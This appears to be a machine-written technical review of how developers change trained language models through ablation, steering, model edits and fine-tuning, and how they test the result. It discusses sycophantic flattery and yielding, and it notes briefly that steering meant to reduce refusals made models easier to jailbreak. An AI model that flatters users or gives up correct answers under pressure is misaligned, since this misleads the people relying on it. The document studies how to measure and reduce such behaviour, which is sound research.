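# Choosing interventions on trained neural networks to change their behaviour

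## What can be changed in a trained network?

An intervention on a trained neural network is a deliberate change to its weights or activations, made to alter its behaviour. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay fixed and are the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from the weights as it processes a particular input, so they differ from one input to another. Developers may want to intervene because a model repeats an outdated fact, answers requests it should refuse, or flatters its users. Training a new model from scratch to fix one fault would be very expensive, so researchers have developed several ways to alter the existing one. Most of what they have learned comes from language models, most of which use a design called the transformer.

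### From text to prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. Its embedding matrix, a large table of weights, holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vectors for its input tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows Meta's LLaMA design, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size for research.

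After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Researchers often measure an intervention's effect by how much it raises or lowers the logit of the correct token.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using several attention heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes how relevant each earlier position is, mixes the vectors there in those proportions, and passes the mixture through its own weight matrices. One pair of matrices in the head determines where the information comes from, and another pair determines what information is carried over.

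The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call a "feed-forward network", processes each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each with two weight vectors. The block compares the first vector with the incoming vector, and the better the match, the larger the neuron's activation. It then multiplies the second vector by that activation and adds the result to the block's output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, calls the two vectors the key and the value, because researchers often picture the block as a memory in which a pattern retrieves stored content. Many current models add a gating matrix to the block, but this picture still applies, and methods for rewriting single facts rely heavily on it.

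### The residual stream

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Both add something to it. If $x^{l}$ is the vector at some position when it enters layer $l$, then

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a^{l}$ is the attention output and $m^{l}$ is the MLP output. The attention block computes $a^{l}$ from $x^{l}$ (and from the vectors at earlier positions), and the MLP block computes $m^{l}$ from $x^{l} + a^{l}$. The equation leaves out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each block uses it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Following them, researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

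If we apply the equation at every layer, the stream at the end of a 32-layer model is the sum of the original embedding and 64 block outputs. Each attention output can be split further into one term per head, because Elhage and colleagues showed that running the heads separately and adding their results is equivalent to the usual compact computation.

This sum makes it practical to intervene on a network's internal computation. One can remove a head's contribution by subtracting its term, which leaves the other terms in place, or add a term that no component produced. If each layer instead overwrote the previous layer's output, deleting a layer would leave the next one without usable input.

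*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components at different layers and positions communicate only through the residual stream. Anything a head in layer 5 contributes to a computation in layer 20 must therefore pass through the stream in between, where a researcher can measure or alter it.

A vector of 4,096 numbers can carry many signals at once, each along its own direction, which is a particular set of proportions among the numbers. A signal written by one layer stays until a later layer cancels it, so a vector added at layer 10 can still have an effect at layer 30. But Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway up a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions. Signals therefore have to share dimensions, which is usually called superposition, and a change along one direction may disturb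 signals along others.

### Why later layers respond

Subtracting a term from the sum accounts exactly for that term's own contribution, but not for its effect on later terms, which are computed from the residual stream. Removing a head in layer 5, for example, changes the input to every layer from that point on, so their outputs change too.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes an attention head's direct effect from the effect of removing it. The direct effect is the amount the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with everything else held fixed. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) had described it for whole attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda found it for single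 heads across several model families. The repair was partial and varied a great deal from one token to the next, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair is an arithmetic effect of the normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is scaled up. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

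Removing the components that produce a behaviour may change it only slightly, because other components can compensate. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers have studied more thoroughly than almost any other. When it completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", three attention heads write the name "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the margin between the right name and the wrong one by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects would predict.

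Gong and colleagues describe the eight as dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think nothing switches on. They reduced a neuron's signal in steps, rather than deleting it, while four language models judged statements true or false, and they measured the downstream components at each step. If a backup switched on, its contribution would stay flat and then jump, but they found roughly straight lines. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those had been opposing it in the untouched model. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair from outside. The main evidence comes from a single task, with directions chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the question is not settled. Both accounts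 matter for planning an intervention, because on either one, removing a component can change the output by far less than the component contributes.

Some networks also no longer use the simple sum. *mHC* (2025), a paper from the developer DeepSeek, replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams and learned mappings that mix them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash use four streams, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Each block collapses the streams into a single vector, computes on it, and spreads its output back across all of them (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026). *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a different design, in which each block takes a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of the fixed sum. One can still delete or add a contribution in such models, but "the stream at layer 10" no longer refers to one vector, and results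 from single-stream models may not carry over unchanged.

### The families of intervention

**Prompting** is the baseline. A new instruction changes the input tokens, and therefore the activations, but leaves the weights and the computation unchanged. Prompting requires only a text box, so an internal intervention that does no better than a well-written instruction is hard to justify.

**Ablation** removes the contribution of a component or a direction by setting it to zero or replacing it with a neutral value, such as its average over many texts. Researchers first used ablation to find out what a part does, but it can also be used to control a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found neurons in a multilingual model that were active mainly for Chinese. When they set those neurons to zero, the model answered in English even when the prompt suggested Chinese.

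**Steering** adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The most common way to find the direction is to collect activations on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on prompts that bring out its opposite, then subtract the average of one set from the average of the other. A multiplier sets the strength. Steering assumes that the behaviour corresponds to something like a straight line in activation space. Whether it does varies between behaviours and has to be tested.

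**Model edits** change a small, chosen set of weights, usually to alter a single fact, such as who holds an office. The editor computes an update that makes the network give the new answer on the target prompts and, as far as possible, keep its old answers on all others. These aims conflict, so the editor has to choose how much priority to give each.

**Fine-tuning** is further training on new data. The developer may train all the weights, or freeze most of them and train the rest. A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and trains small additional ones alongside them, so a model with billions of weights may need only a few million trainable numbers. The developer has to choose where in the network to make an ablation or an edit, but fine-tuning requires only examples of the wanted behaviour. Training then adjusts whichever of the free weights reduce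 the error, including some that the developer would not have thought to change.

People use any of these techniques for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge or an ability from a model. In practice, the families differ mainly in how much access to the model they require and how permanent their changes are.

| Intervention | What changes | Run time or permanent | Access needed | Data needed | How to undo it |
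|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text only | Run time | Text input | None, or a few examples in the prompt | Delete the text |
| Ablation | The output of a component, or one direction in the activations | Usually run time; permanent if one zeroes the weights | Activations, or weights | Examples for finding the component; sample texts if the neutral value is an average | Stop intervening, or reload the old weights |
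| Steering | Activations at one or more layers | Run time | Activations | Contrasting sets of prompts | Set the strength to zero |
| Model edit | A small set of chosen weights | Permanent | Weights, and usually gradients | The new fact, plus prompts whose answers should stay the same | Subtract the stored update, or reload the old weights |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights, or small added matrices | Permanent, though added matrices are detachable | Weights and gradients, or a provider's fine-tuning service | A training set that shows the wanted behaviour | Reload the old weights, or detach the added matrices |

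Anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can easily undo a permanent change. Permanence matters more once the developer releases the weights. Steering and run-time ablation exist only in the software that runs the model, so someone who downloads only the weights gets the model without them. An edit or a fine-tune is stored in the weights, although the same person may be able to reverse it by training the model further.

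In their survey, Zhang and colleagues rate targeted changes to the weights, which include model edits and fine-tuning of selected parts, as high in strength and low in side effects. They rate ablation and steering as moderate on both. These are summary judgements over a large literature with different models and tests, and they depend on the change landing on the parts that produce the behaviour. If it misses, they warn, the behaviour may survive or shift elsewhere and other abilities may suffer, so the low rating for side effects is better taken as a hope than as a measurement.

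A developer whose model agrees with whatever its users say could write a firmer instruction, subtract a "flattery" direction from the activations at a middle layer, disable a few attention heads, or fine-tune the model on a thousand examples of polite disagreement. Any of these might work, but each might also make the model contradict users who are right, or behave well only on questions that resemble the developer's examples. To remove an unwanted behaviour or add a missing one, a developer has to decide what to change, where in the network to change it, and how to check that the change worked.

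## How is an intended change stated so that it can be tested?

Suppose a developer wants to update a model's knowledge of who governs Mexico, or to stop it flattering its users. The developer can test whether an intervention achieved either aim only after deciding which inputs count and which outputs are acceptable. In practice this means writing three lists: inputs on which the behaviour should change, related inputs to which the change should extend, and inputs on which nothing should change. The last list is the hardest to write because in principle it contains every other input. The developer can test only a sample of it, and the most informative cases are usually those closest to the inputs that should change.

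### Correcting an outdated fact

Claudia Sheinbaum became president of Mexico in October 2024, so a model that learned from older text may still name her predecessor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses this example to show how researchers score a model edit. They check whether the model answers "Who is the president of Mexico?" with the new name, whether it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Papers on editing usually call these three measures reliability, generality and locality.

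*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) defines specificity as agreement with the old model, not with the truth. If the model was wrong about the president of Brazil before an edit to a different fact, it should still give the same wrong answer afterwards.

Rewording the question is a fairly weak test of generalisation. An edit that makes Sheinbaum the president of Mexico should also change the answer to "In which city was the president of Mexico born?" *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) measures this as "portability", with questions that require a step of reasoning or use another name for the subject. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also includes questions that chain several facts. The list of things to preserve needs difficult cases too. The answer to "Who was president of Mexico in 2020?" should still be López Obrador,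 but an edit that attaches Sheinbaum's name to every mention of the office would change it.

Counting right answers hides how close the model came to a different one, so some researchers score probabilities instead. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, worked with CounterFact, a dataset of true facts, each paired with a false answer for the editor to insert. One fact might be that Paris is in France. Let $p$ be the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p^{*}$ its probability afterwards. The rewrite score is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

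$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p^{*} - p}{1 - p}$$

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts and averages the results. If the probability on those prompts rises only from 0.02 to 0.50, the paraphrase score is 0.49, and the edit's effect depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt.

For specificity, Hase and colleagues use prompts about similar subjects, such as Marseille in place of Paris, where the new answer would be wrong. The neighbourhood score is

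$$\text{neighbourhood} = 1 - \frac{|p^{*} - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the largest possible change in the probability, so 1 means no change and 0 means the greatest possible change. If the new answer's probability for a neighbour rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the score is 1 − 0.20/0.95, or 0.79, which is fairly high even though the wrong answer has become five times as likely. The formula also measures only the new answer's probability. If an edit made the model place Paris in Italy and the model also began to place Marseille in Spain, the probability of "Italy" for Marseille might barely change and the score would stay near 1. A test should therefore also check that the neighbour's old answer is still the model's first choice.

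### Stopping flattery

Developers need to define flattery before they can measure it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement with a true one, and treats praise of the user as a third behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may need different fixes. Developers therefore need at least one measure for praise and another for agreement.

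Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excessive praise as praise beyond what the user's contribution warrants:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_{0} + \beta_{1}(V - E)\big)$$

$P$ adds up the strength of the praise in each sentence of the response. $W$ is the amount of praise warranted, which grows the more the quality of the contribution, $V$, exceeds the ability expected of that user, $E$. Warm congratulations for simple arithmetic are therefore acceptable for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps $W$ within bounds, and the constants were fitted to human judgements. Excess praise is calculated separately for the person, the process and the result, then combined in a weighted sum.

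By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The topic mattered more than the model. Claude's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry questions, so a test made only of chemistry questions would have shown almost no excessive praise. Judging when praise is excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers, working only from the definition of praise, agreed moderately with the authors' labels (an average kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

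Because the formula stops at zero, a model that never praises anyone gets a perfect score. The developer therefore has to add deserved praise to the list of things to preserve.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) show the same problem with agreement in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They ask a model a question, then reply according to whether its answer was right. If the answer was right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. The share of right answers that the model then abandons is its rate of unsupported yielding. If the answer was wrong, the model receives a note containing real evidence, and the share of wrong answers it corrects is its rate of rational updating. A model that never changes its mind scores zero on both, which is the best possible score for unsupported yielding but the worst for rational updating.

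Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, unsupported yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, which would be a success on most sycophancy tests, but rational updating fell by 53.7 points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) recommends a similar check, comparing how often a model adopts a position when the user endorses it with how often it does so when a source described as reliable endorses it.

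### Measures for the rest of the model

Both cases also need measures of general ability, coherence and durability, and the inputs differ a good deal between them.

| Measure | Outdated fact | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the target | Names Sheinbaum when asked directly | Less excess praise, less unsupported yielding |
| Generalisation | Rewordings, other names for the office, questions that use the fact as a step | New topics, longer conversations, users who only hint at their expertise |
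| Specificity | Other countries' presidents, Mexico's earlier presidents | Earned praise, agreement with true claims, updating on evidence |
| General ability | Accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning tests | The same tests |
| Coherence | Fluent, consistent text when the model writes at length about Mexico | Fluent answers that still address the question |
| Durability | Same answer after later edits or training | Same behaviour after later training, and when a user keeps pushing |

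For general ability, researchers compare accuracy before and after the intervention on benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). These tests can miss damage to behaviours closely related to the one being changed. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering meant to stop models refusing harmless requests. They checked whether the steered models kept their unrelated abilities, whether they still refused harmful requests, and whether they still did so under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The models largely passed the first two checks but became substantially easier to jailbreak. An equivalent test for flattery would check whether the model still revises its answer when given good evidence by a user who is rude or surrounds the evidence with irrelevant remarks.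 Researchers cannot list every such case in advance, which is one reason to automate the search for side effects.

Coherence is easy to overlook when the test requires only a one-word answer. One measure of it is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token when a language model predicts the text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports it alongside a tournament in which a judge model picks the better of two responses. But fluent text can be irrelevant to the question, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, have a judge model score fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the intended behaviour separately, each from 0 to 2. They combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give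 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

To measure durability, one repeats the other tests after a later change to the model. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) repeats them after a sequence of further edits, since a fact that holds after a single edit may be lost after a hundred more.

### Controls that make a result credible

An intervention can do well on all of these measures because the developer tuned it on the test questions, or because any disturbance of that size would have had a similar effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, designed a procedure to rule out both explanations when testing steering, and most of it would suit other interventions. Raj tested four models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, on seven behaviours, including sycophancy. Of the 1,500 sycophancy examples, Raj used 900 to compute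 the steering direction, 300 to choose the settings, and 300 only for the final test.

For each behaviour, Raj chose a layer and tried nine strengths, from −2 to 2. A strength was acceptable only if accuracy on each of three ability benchmarks fell by no more than a fixed limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, judged by the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. Raj took the acceptable strength with the largest effect on the behaviour and froze it. If that setting then failed on new data, Raj counted it as a failure and made no second attempt.

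The effect on behaviour was almost the same on both sets of data, with an average gain in probability of 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the held-out data. The ability results were less consistent. Every chosen setting had met its budget during selection, but on new data only 9 of 24 settings with the 1-point budget passed both the behaviour and the ability tests, compared with 40 of 55 with the 3-point budget and 43 of 56 with the 5-point budget. Raj notes that some of the failures at 1 point may reflect wide confidence intervals and not real damage. A pass also covers only the abilities tested. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the three protected benchmarks, fell by an average of 10.24 points, although only 14 of the 56 individual results were clear declines.

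Testing several strengths also makes comparisons between methods fairer, because a method will look harmless at a weak setting and effective at a strong one. Yang and colleagues measured how side effects grew with the intended effect for a range of steering methods on two Gemma models. None produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also producing more side effects, although some had beaten prompting on narrower tests. Comparing steering only with the unmodified model would not have shown this.

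Random controls test whether steering in any direction would have worked. Raj compared the steering directions with random directions of the same length, with directions computed from the same examples after shuffling their labels, and with random directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering directions did. The average effect of each kind of control was close to zero.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, and fixed the pass criteria before they saw the results. None of 320 purely random directions matched its average effect. For a harder test, they made another 320 by randomly swapping which member of each pair of examples counted as sycophantic. Four of these beat the real direction, so it missed the significance threshold of 0.01 and failed. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real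 one, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 (1 would mean identical).

Swapping labels at random can leave much of the original direction in place, which makes this control stricter than it looks and a failure harder to interpret. It also complicates Raj's comparison, because shuffled directions point along the real one about as often as against it. Their effects can average out to zero even if many of them are strong, so researchers should report the whole spread of effects.

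Luo and colleagues still counted the result as a failure after finding this explanation for it, as criteria fixed in advance are meant to ensure. They had also required the direction to beat the controls on the prompts where it worked worst, and it failed against every kind of control on those prompts. For flattery, a developer might write down beforehand that excess praise must fall by half on held-out conversations, that rational updating and benchmark accuracy may each fall by at most three points, and that the intervention must do better than the best available prompt. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they are only a useful test if the developer chooses them before seeing the results.

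### Why better probabilities may not mean better text

Many tests, including Raj's main one, give the model two possible answers and divide the probability of the wanted answer by the combined probability of both. This takes little compute and is precise, but it leaves out everything else the model might write. Suppose the probability of the wanted answer rises from 0.01 to 0.03 while that of the unwanted one stays at 0.01. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but 96% of the probability is still on other continuations, so a user might never see a difference.

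The format of the question also affects the result. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to itself and asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. The model chose yes when the prompt listed yes and no as options, but without the list it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. A multiple-choice question supplies the wanted answer and needs only one token in reply. In free text, the model has to produce the behaviour unprompted and sustain it for hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Tests of model edits often use teacher forcing, which similarly supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer and so inflates the score.

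Text alone can also make an intervention look less effective than it is. Pres and colleagues also steered the model towards short-term rewards and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, but at the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so the model could easily have chosen the immediate car in another sample. Both the probabilities and several samples of text are worth recording.

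When Raj had the steered models write freely, steering changed sycophancy as intended. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 1.35 with steering against sycophancy, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. The hallucination score, however, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or against it. In 12 of 288 sets of responses, at least one response never ended, which a two-option test cannot reveal.

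A language model assigned these scores, and Raj did not check them against human ratings. When Luo and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human ratings, it scored only 0.562, where 1 is perfect, which they considered too low to base any verdict on. Before relying on such a judge to measure flattery, a developer should have people rate a sample of the same responses.

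## What do modularity and localisation assume?

Localisation is the assumption that a behaviour has a place in the network that can be found. Modularity is the assumption that this place can be changed without disrupting the rest of the network. For example, before a developer disables a few attention heads to stop a model flattering its users, someone has to find those heads, and the developer has to expect the model to work as before in other respects. Evidence for one assumption is easy to mistake for evidence for the other, and localisation can mean more than one thing, so it helps to divide the two assumptions into four claims.

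### Four claims

The weakest claim, dependence, is that the behaviour depends on a small set of parts, so disturbing them changes it more than disturbing the same number of parts elsewhere. Exclusivity is the claim that no other parts can do the same job. Separability, or modularity in the strict sense, is the claim that someone can change those parts without changing other behaviour. Persistence is the claim that the same parts still do the job after further training.

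Any of these assumptions can fail while others hold. GPT-2 small depends on three heads to write the name "Mary", but other heads compensate when researchers remove them, so dependence holds without exclusivity. If one head were the only source of both a model's flattery and its deserved praise, removing it would stop the flattery but also the deserved praise. A set of parts that passes every test today may have a different role after the next round of training, and researchers can discover this only by comparing the model before and after.

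Different interventions rely on different claims.

| Intervention | Dependence | Exclusivity | Separability | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Needed | Needed, or the behaviour may survive | Needed | Needed if training will continue |
| Steering | Needs only a direction that influences the behaviour | Not needed | Needed | Needed if the same vector has to work on the retrained model |
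| Model edit | Needs only weights that can override the old answer | Needed for wordings that reach the old answer by another route | Needed | Needed if more edits or training will follow |
| Fine-tuning all weights | Not needed | Not needed | Needed in a weaker form | Not needed |
| Unlearning | Needed if the change is targeted | Needed | Needed | Needed if others can train the model |

Steering requires few assumptions about modularity and localisation because it adds a signal. The vector has to influence the behaviour downstream, but the model need not normally produce the behaviour that way. Ablation only removes something, so it fails if another part of the model can compensate. Unlearning requires the strongest assumptions, since someone who wants the knowledge back may look for a way to reach it that the developer missed, or train the model again.

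A developer who fine-tunes all the weights still hopes that behaviours missing from the training data will stay the same. This assumes that some change to the weights would leave those behaviours intact and that training will find it.

### Where the assumptions come from

In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described systems he called nearly decomposable, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example was a well-insulated building divided into rooms by good but imperfect walls, with each room divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The system is nearly decomposable if $r_{ij}$ is below some small number $\varepsilon$ whenever the two cubicles are in different rooms. Each room settles at its own temperature within a few hours, almost independently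 of the others, and after a few days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

On this definition, separability is a matter of degree and depends on the timescale. A heater in one room barely affects the other rooms in the first hour but eventually warms them all. Similarly, the side effects of one model edit might be too small to notice but add up over several hundred edits.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny minority of all conceivable systems but common in nature, because complex things evolve much faster when they can be built from stable smaller ones. This reasoning may not apply to neural networks, because ordinary training adjusts all the weights together and never has to assemble finished parts. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a trained network is nearly decomposable.

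Philosophers of causation use "modularity" in a related sense. A causal model gives each variable its own equation, which computes it from its direct causes. To predict what happens when someone sets a variable by hand, we delete that variable's equation and keep the rest. The prediction is right only if the model is modular, meaning that setting the variable leaves the other equations unchanged. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) used a principle of this kind to defend the causal Markov condition, which says roughly that once we know a variable's direct causes, its own value gives us no further information about anything except its effects. They argued that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the causal Markov condition.

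Cartwright, in *Modularity*, argues that causality can exist without modularity, although several philosophers and economists consider modularity universal. Suppose a single pump serves both the radiators and the hot taps in a house. The pump affects both, but nobody can alter how it drives the radiators without also altering how it drives the taps. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in their original argument and restated it. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) contends that the argument is invalid and that, in any case, its conclusion is substantially weaker than the condition they set out to defend.

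A neural network is modular in its arithmetic, in the sense that if a researcher overwrites one activation, every later layer still applies the same weights. This does not imply that larger units, such as "the flattery heads" or "the stored fact about Mexico", can be changed independently. The model uses the same weight matrices on every input, so changing them for one question can alter the answers to many others.

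### Inferring function from damage

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem when they studied people with brain injuries to learn how the mind is organised. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised what she called the locality assumption, that undamaged components keep working as they did before the injury. Under this assumption, a patient's loss of knowledge about living things but not other objects suggests that the mind has a separate component for living things. Farah argued that the assumption is probably not correct in general. She reached more plausible conclusions about this impairment, and about two others in visual attention and face recognition, by treating the brain's processing as graded, distributed and interactive.

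Farah supported her case with computational models, and Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how exactly those models violated locality. The same question applies to a transformer. After an ablation, the remaining components follow the same rules as before but produce different outputs, and those outputs determine whether the intervention works.

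Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of a few hundred others stopped only some of the games, in some cases just one.

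The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits. If a lesion affected only Donkey Kong, that game happened to need a function that the other two did not, so the transistor was not specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording expected that the pattern would not hold for other games. They thought the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, so that each test involved only one function.

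The processor does have modules, including registers and an arithmetic unit, but removing single transistors does not reveal them. Removing the right transistor would block Donkey Kong on a machine that only ever ran these three games. If the machine also had to run a fourth game, that game might fail unexpectedly. A language model receives an enormous range of inputs, so an ablation that seems specific on a short list of tests may still have removed something general.

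### Evidence that networks form separate parts

One reason to expect localisation is the view of an MLP block as a memory. If a neuron's key matches mentions of the Mexican presidency and its value raises the score of a particular name, then a fact might be stored in a handful of neurons. Researchers have found that many value vectors promote recognisable groups of words, and that suppressing or amplifying selected neurons changes a model's factual predictions. But when others re-examined these "knowledge neurons" in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, the interventions usually shifted the probability of an answer without changing which answer the model gave. The same search method also identified neurons for points of grammar. This evidence supports dependence only weakly and has little bearing on the other three claims.

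Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by a more direct method. They trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. Then they learned a mask that kept or deleted each weight $w_i$:

$$w_i' = w_i\, b_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

One way to find a module is to train a mask over a network's weights on only one part of the task, with a penalty for keeping weights, so that the mask deletes the weights that part does not need. The surviving weights are the module for that part. Inverting the mask deletes the module and keeps the rest, which shows whether anything else depended on it.

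Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add each of two pairs of numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The networks learned a separate adder for each pair, although one could have served both. When the researchers deleted the weights for the first pair from a simple feed-forward network, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes its input in steps, accuracy fell to 2% on the first pair and stayed at 100% on the second.

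They concluded that networks tend to use different weights for different functions, but also tend not to reuse weights when the same function is needed twice. The amount of sharing depended more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same computation. Someone planning an intervention could remove either set of weights used for addition with little harm to the other, but would have to find both to stop the network from adding altogether.

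The duplication also affects generalisation. Csordás and colleagues tested an LSTM and a small transformer on SCAN, a dataset in which the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Both used separate weights for certain combinations of commands, even though the same rules applied to every combination. A correction based on some combinations might therefore not affect the others.

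In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered almost only to one class. Without the weights for "airplane", the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. All of these networks were small by current standards. Csordás and colleagues also cautioned that even the separation between addition and multiplication might not be enough to prevent interference when one of them changes.

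### Circuits in networks with sparse weights

Later work has mostly looked for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. Mechanisms can also be described in other ways. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that researchers in the 1990s modelled recurrent networks as finite-state machines. This report uses circuits because describing a mechanism as a circuit identifies parts that one could remove or change.

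In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code in a way that makes circuits easier to isolate. At each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while the model still did the task well, fixing each removed component at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

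The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another classifies it as single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues found that a model could still do a task when they removed everything except the task's circuit, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. This is good evidence for dependence and, on these tasks, for exclusivity, since no other part of the model made up for the loss. Separability is less certain. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of its nodes had a single clear meaning across the whole training data.

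Another circuit decides how many brackets close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is encouraging because an explanation found in a sparse model correctly predicted a failure in dense ones.

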